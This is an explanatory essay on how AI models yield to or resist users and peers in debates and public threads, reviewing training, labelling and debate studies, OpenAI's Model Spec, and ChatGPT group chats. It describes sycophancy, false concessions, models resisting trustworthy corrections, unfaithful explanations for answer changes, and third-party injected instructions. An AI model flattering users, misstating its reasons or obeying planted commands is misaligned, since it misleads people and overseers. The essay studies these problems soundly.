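Balanced training also meant that the order of speakers made little difference. Before this training, when the 70-billion-parameter model debated a smaller one, the pair was 8.7 points less accurate if the larger model went first, because it was then also the first to be swayed by the other's answers. Training raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

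Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made a trained model switch answers. They could predict about 96% of the smaller Llama model's decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other debater sounded had no significant effect, which is desirable when many users are insistent. But the model relied on how plausible each answer seemed given what it already knew. That works for trivia, where a model can often recognise a right answer it failed to produce. It would work less well for a flood that happened this week, because a true report of an event the model has never heard of may seem no more plausible than a rumour.

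### Holistic DPO

The second method comes from Tan and colleagues, who built the DuET-PD benchmark. They started from conversations in which a user argued with Llama-3.1-8B for three turns, and had GPT-4o mini write an ideal reply to each user message, refuting misleading ones and accepting valid corrections. Each turn produced two training pairs, one that favoured the ideal reply over the model's own and one that favoured the right answer afterwards. Further examples rewarded right answers given before the user objected. The "Holistic" set contains all of these, while the "Resist" set leaves out the accepted corrections.

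The researchers also tried simply telling the model to be cautious, consider the evidence and accept correct information. They tested every version on general knowledge and reasoning questions and on questions with one safe answer. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the model's overall accuracy if every answer received three objections and the user was right whenever the model was wrong.

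| Questions | Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Untrained | 96.7% | 98.7% | 63% |
| General | Cautious prompt | 94.8% | 98.6% | 64% |
| General | Resist | 6.6% | 14.4% | 43% |
| General | Holistic | 73.5% | 89.4% | 66% |
| Safety | Untrained | 94.2% | 71.7% | 24% |
| Safety | Cautious prompt | 81.1% | 87.3% | 38% |
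| Safety | Resist | 0.7% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Safety | Holistic | 14.0% | 70.3% | 84% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise the safety results, where Holistic training made the model far harder to mislead and almost as likely to accept corrections as before. The method helped much less on general questions. The model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers, and its final accuracy was only about three points higher than that of the untrained model, which followed the user almost every time.

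The safety questions may also have been easier to learn because they allowed a shortcut that the photograph-dating questions did not. Misleading users always argued for an unsafe answer and helpful users for the safe one, so a model could do well by learning to pick the safe answer regardless of who supported it.

The model given resist training had the highest final accuracy on safety questions, although it accepted almost no corrections. Both kinds of training had raised the accuracy of first answers to about 90%, which left few mistakes to correct. Whether rejecting corrections lowers accuracy therefore depends on how often the model's first answers are right and how often objectors are right. A training set with equal numbers of good and bad objections may not match the objections a chatbot gets from the public.

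Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Ma and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which found that training on one kind of case could worsen performance on the other, used the same Llama-3.1-8B model. These results are good evidence about which training data to include, but we can't use the percentages to predict how a current commercial model would respond to that data.

The companies that make commercial models have mostly described the problem as too much agreement. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after it withdrew an overly flattering update in 2025, OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Developers who measure only agreement can make a model too resistant to correction without noticing. Claude Opus 5, which resisted trustworthy sources as well as users in Shapira and colleagues' tests, may be an example. Sycophancy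 also persists on some subjects. A 2026 analysis by Anthropic, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, found it in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which the company described as exceptions. Neither the user nor the model can check much on these subjects, or on the personal choices where models yielded most to a persistent user.

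### Telling a model who tends to agree

Developers can give a model information about the other participants instead of changing its weights. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) told models how sycophantic each of the other models was. A user asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the user was correct. They then saw one another's verdicts and could change their own, for five rounds in all.

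To compute the scores, the researchers first asked each model a separate set of questions without mentioning a user's opinion. They kept the questions where the model's answer differed from the one the user would assert. The score is the share of these where the model then called the user correct. A model that disagreed with the user on 200 questions and gave in on 30 would score 0.15. Other versions used the model's probability of agreeing, or its behaviour in practice discussions. No version requires knowing the right answers.

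The researchers turned the scores into four labels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", and showed them next to each model's verdict. When the labels were based on the models' behaviour before any discussion, the final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often than without labels. On 15 new subjects, with the same scores, the gain was 14 points. Without labels, accuracy fell as the discussion went on.

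The gain is less impressive than it looks because the user was always wrong. A model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%, so the experiment couldn't detect stubbornness. A fairer test would include users who are right. The prompt that explained the labels also referred to "the user's incorrect stance", which may have revealed the answer. Random labels reduced sycophancy somewhat too, though generally less than the real ones, so the prompt's wording probably accounts for part of the effect.

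The scores measure agreement with the user, not with the other participants, so a model that resists users might still copy its peers.

### Scoring human participants

Kasprova and colleagues scored only AI models. Their method requires asking the same question with and without a user's opinion, which a developer can do with a model. But people in a thread usually reply once, after reading what others wrote, so nobody knows what they would have said otherwise.

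If a platform instead treated frequent agreement with earlier replies as a sign of following them, it would penalize people for being right. Suppose the first reply to a yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time. Someone who checks independently and is right 90% of the time will agree with it in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), while someone who tosses a coin will agree in 50%. The platform would therefore rate the coin-tosser as more independent than the checker.

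Like any trust score for a person, it would also penalise newcomers and ignore differences between subjects. People could manipulate it, for instance by disagreeing in threads they don't care about to look independent before joining a campaign they do care about. Threads also lack the hidden rating stage that stops Community Notes contributors from copying results.

Scoring what each reply adds to the thread would be safer than scoring the person who wrote it. P5's link is worth checking even if P5 joined yesterday.

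### Mixing agreeable and resistant debaters

A group might benefit from having both participants who give in too easily and participants who never do. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* by giving each debater one of eight personalities. These ranged from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony ahead of accuracy. The debaters were Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

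The paper recommends a mixture because groups of peacemakers did worst and the best groups often combined peacemakers with troublemakers. The evidence for mixing is weak, though. On a set of common-sense questions, two copies of Qwen scored between 81.98% and 83.87% across 45 combinations, a spread that chance could easily produce. When Qwen debated Llama on the same questions, accuracy was highest with two troublemakers. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, on a harder set of questions. Choosing the best of many combinations after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the benefit.

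Adding a judge made a clearer difference. Without one, two copies of Qwen with no assigned personality scored 83.62% on the common-sense questions, less than the 85.50% Qwen scored alone. In 81.71% of the cases where they disagreed and one was right, they failed to agree on the right answer. When another copy of Qwen read the debate and chose between the answers, accuracy rose to 86.65%, and the judge chose wrongly in 41.27% of the disagreements. Instructing the judge to be more or less agreeable hardly mattered.

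A chatbot can't assign personalities to the people in a thread, but its software could run such a debate before posting. One instance could defend 2019, another could argue for the corrections, and a third could choose between them. The judge's advantage fits Kim and Khashabi's finding that models abandon fewer right answers when they compare both positions side by side. It also suggests that developers should focus on how the system makes its final decision, since tuning the debaters' personalities had so little effect.

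### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. In an early 2025 version, OpenAI already addressed sycophancy by asking for a model that behaves like a "firm sounding board", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values behind the version of 29 October 2026, two of which are faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency.

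Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty in the Model Spec as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This implies that a model should admit errors and not claim more certainty than it has when users dispute its answer. It also counts against false concessions, since a model that agrees with P1 to end an argument is misstating what it knows.

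The new text also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes this passage and sums up OpenAI's position as letting people make their own mistakes after a warning. That is sensible for decisions. If P1 wants to share the photograph, the model can explain why it is probably old and leave the choice to P1. That doesn't mean the model should defer to P1 about the photograph's date.

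OpenAI's chain of command governs conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This settles many disputes over what a model should do, but it can't settle contradictory corrections. If P1 and P4 are both users, they have the same rank. More importantly, they are making incompatible claims about a photograph's date, not giving instructions, and a person's rank doesn't determine whether their claim is true.

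It is also unclear who counts as a user in a public thread. The person who tagged the model does, but the others may only be third parties whose posts the model reads. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed being misled by a third party as a risk, such as through malicious instructions hidden in a website, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version gives third-party manipulation its own category. Treating repliers as third parties would protect the model from a reply that orders it to say "this week". But P5 would be a third party too, so the model needs to ignore third parties' commands while still considering their evidence.

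The Spec's new subsection on context explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. P1's insistence is good evidence of what P1 believes or wants, but very weak evidence about the date. A model that confused the two would be following the mood of the thread while appearing to pay attention to context.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action. A rule such as "change your answer only when someone gives new evidence" is easy to test, but it would stop a model from correcting a slip that it noticed itself. An honest and open-minded character could lead the model to correct that slip, but it doesn't determine how much P4's claim to have been at the station should count.

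Hard examples could narrow that gap. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so a model doesn't learn from them how to handle difficult cases. The station thread, as it stands before P5 replies, would be a better test than a rude user who is plainly wrong, because several people object, some of them may be right, and the model's first answer was only a reasonable guess.

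### Group chats in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's group chats are smaller and less anonymous than a thread on X. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Gruber (2025), people join through a link that can be shared with one to twenty others, and anyone in the group can pass it on. Each person sets up a profile with a name, username and photo.

These features make it easier to see who wrote what, but they don't show who is reliable, and someone losing an argument can invite friends who agree with them. When a user adds someone to an existing conversation, ChatGPT copies the conversation into a new group chat. Several people who weren't there when the model gave its reasons can then object to an answer it gave one person in private. The model should restate those reasons before it responds to the newcomers.

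Group members may also want different things from the model. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override some of the Model Spec's defaults. An override in a private chat affects only the person who asked for it, but if one member of a group asked for confident answers without caveats, everyone would get them, including those who wanted to know how sure the model was.

### What a good public reply contains

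OpenAI's definition of honesty suggests that a revised answer should include the previous answer, the new one and how certain the model is. OpenAI also values human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. That is a reason to also include evidence that readers can check.

Before P5 replies in the station thread, the model could post: "I said 2019, but I can't confirm that. People here also suggest 2021 and this week, and nobody has posted anything that settles it. P4, do you have a photo from that day?" The model would then be withdrawing its claim without adopting either of the others, and asking for evidence that could resolve the dispute.

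After P5 replies, the model could post: "I'm back to 2019, and more confident than before. The page P5 linked was archived in 2019 and shows this photograph, so the photo can't be from 2021 or this week. P4 may have seen a different flood there. The page doesn't show exactly when the picture was taken." The reply credits the link and leaves out how many people had said "this week", because the answer didn't depend on that number. It also tells P4 which part of their claim the page contradicts.

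A model can give a well-written but false explanation for changing its answer, as Hu and Qu's models did after repeated text had changed theirs. Developers could check a draft reply by running the model again without the evidence cited as the reason for the change. If the model still answers 2019 with the same confidence when P5's link is missing, the link didn't change its answer and shouldn't be given as the reason.
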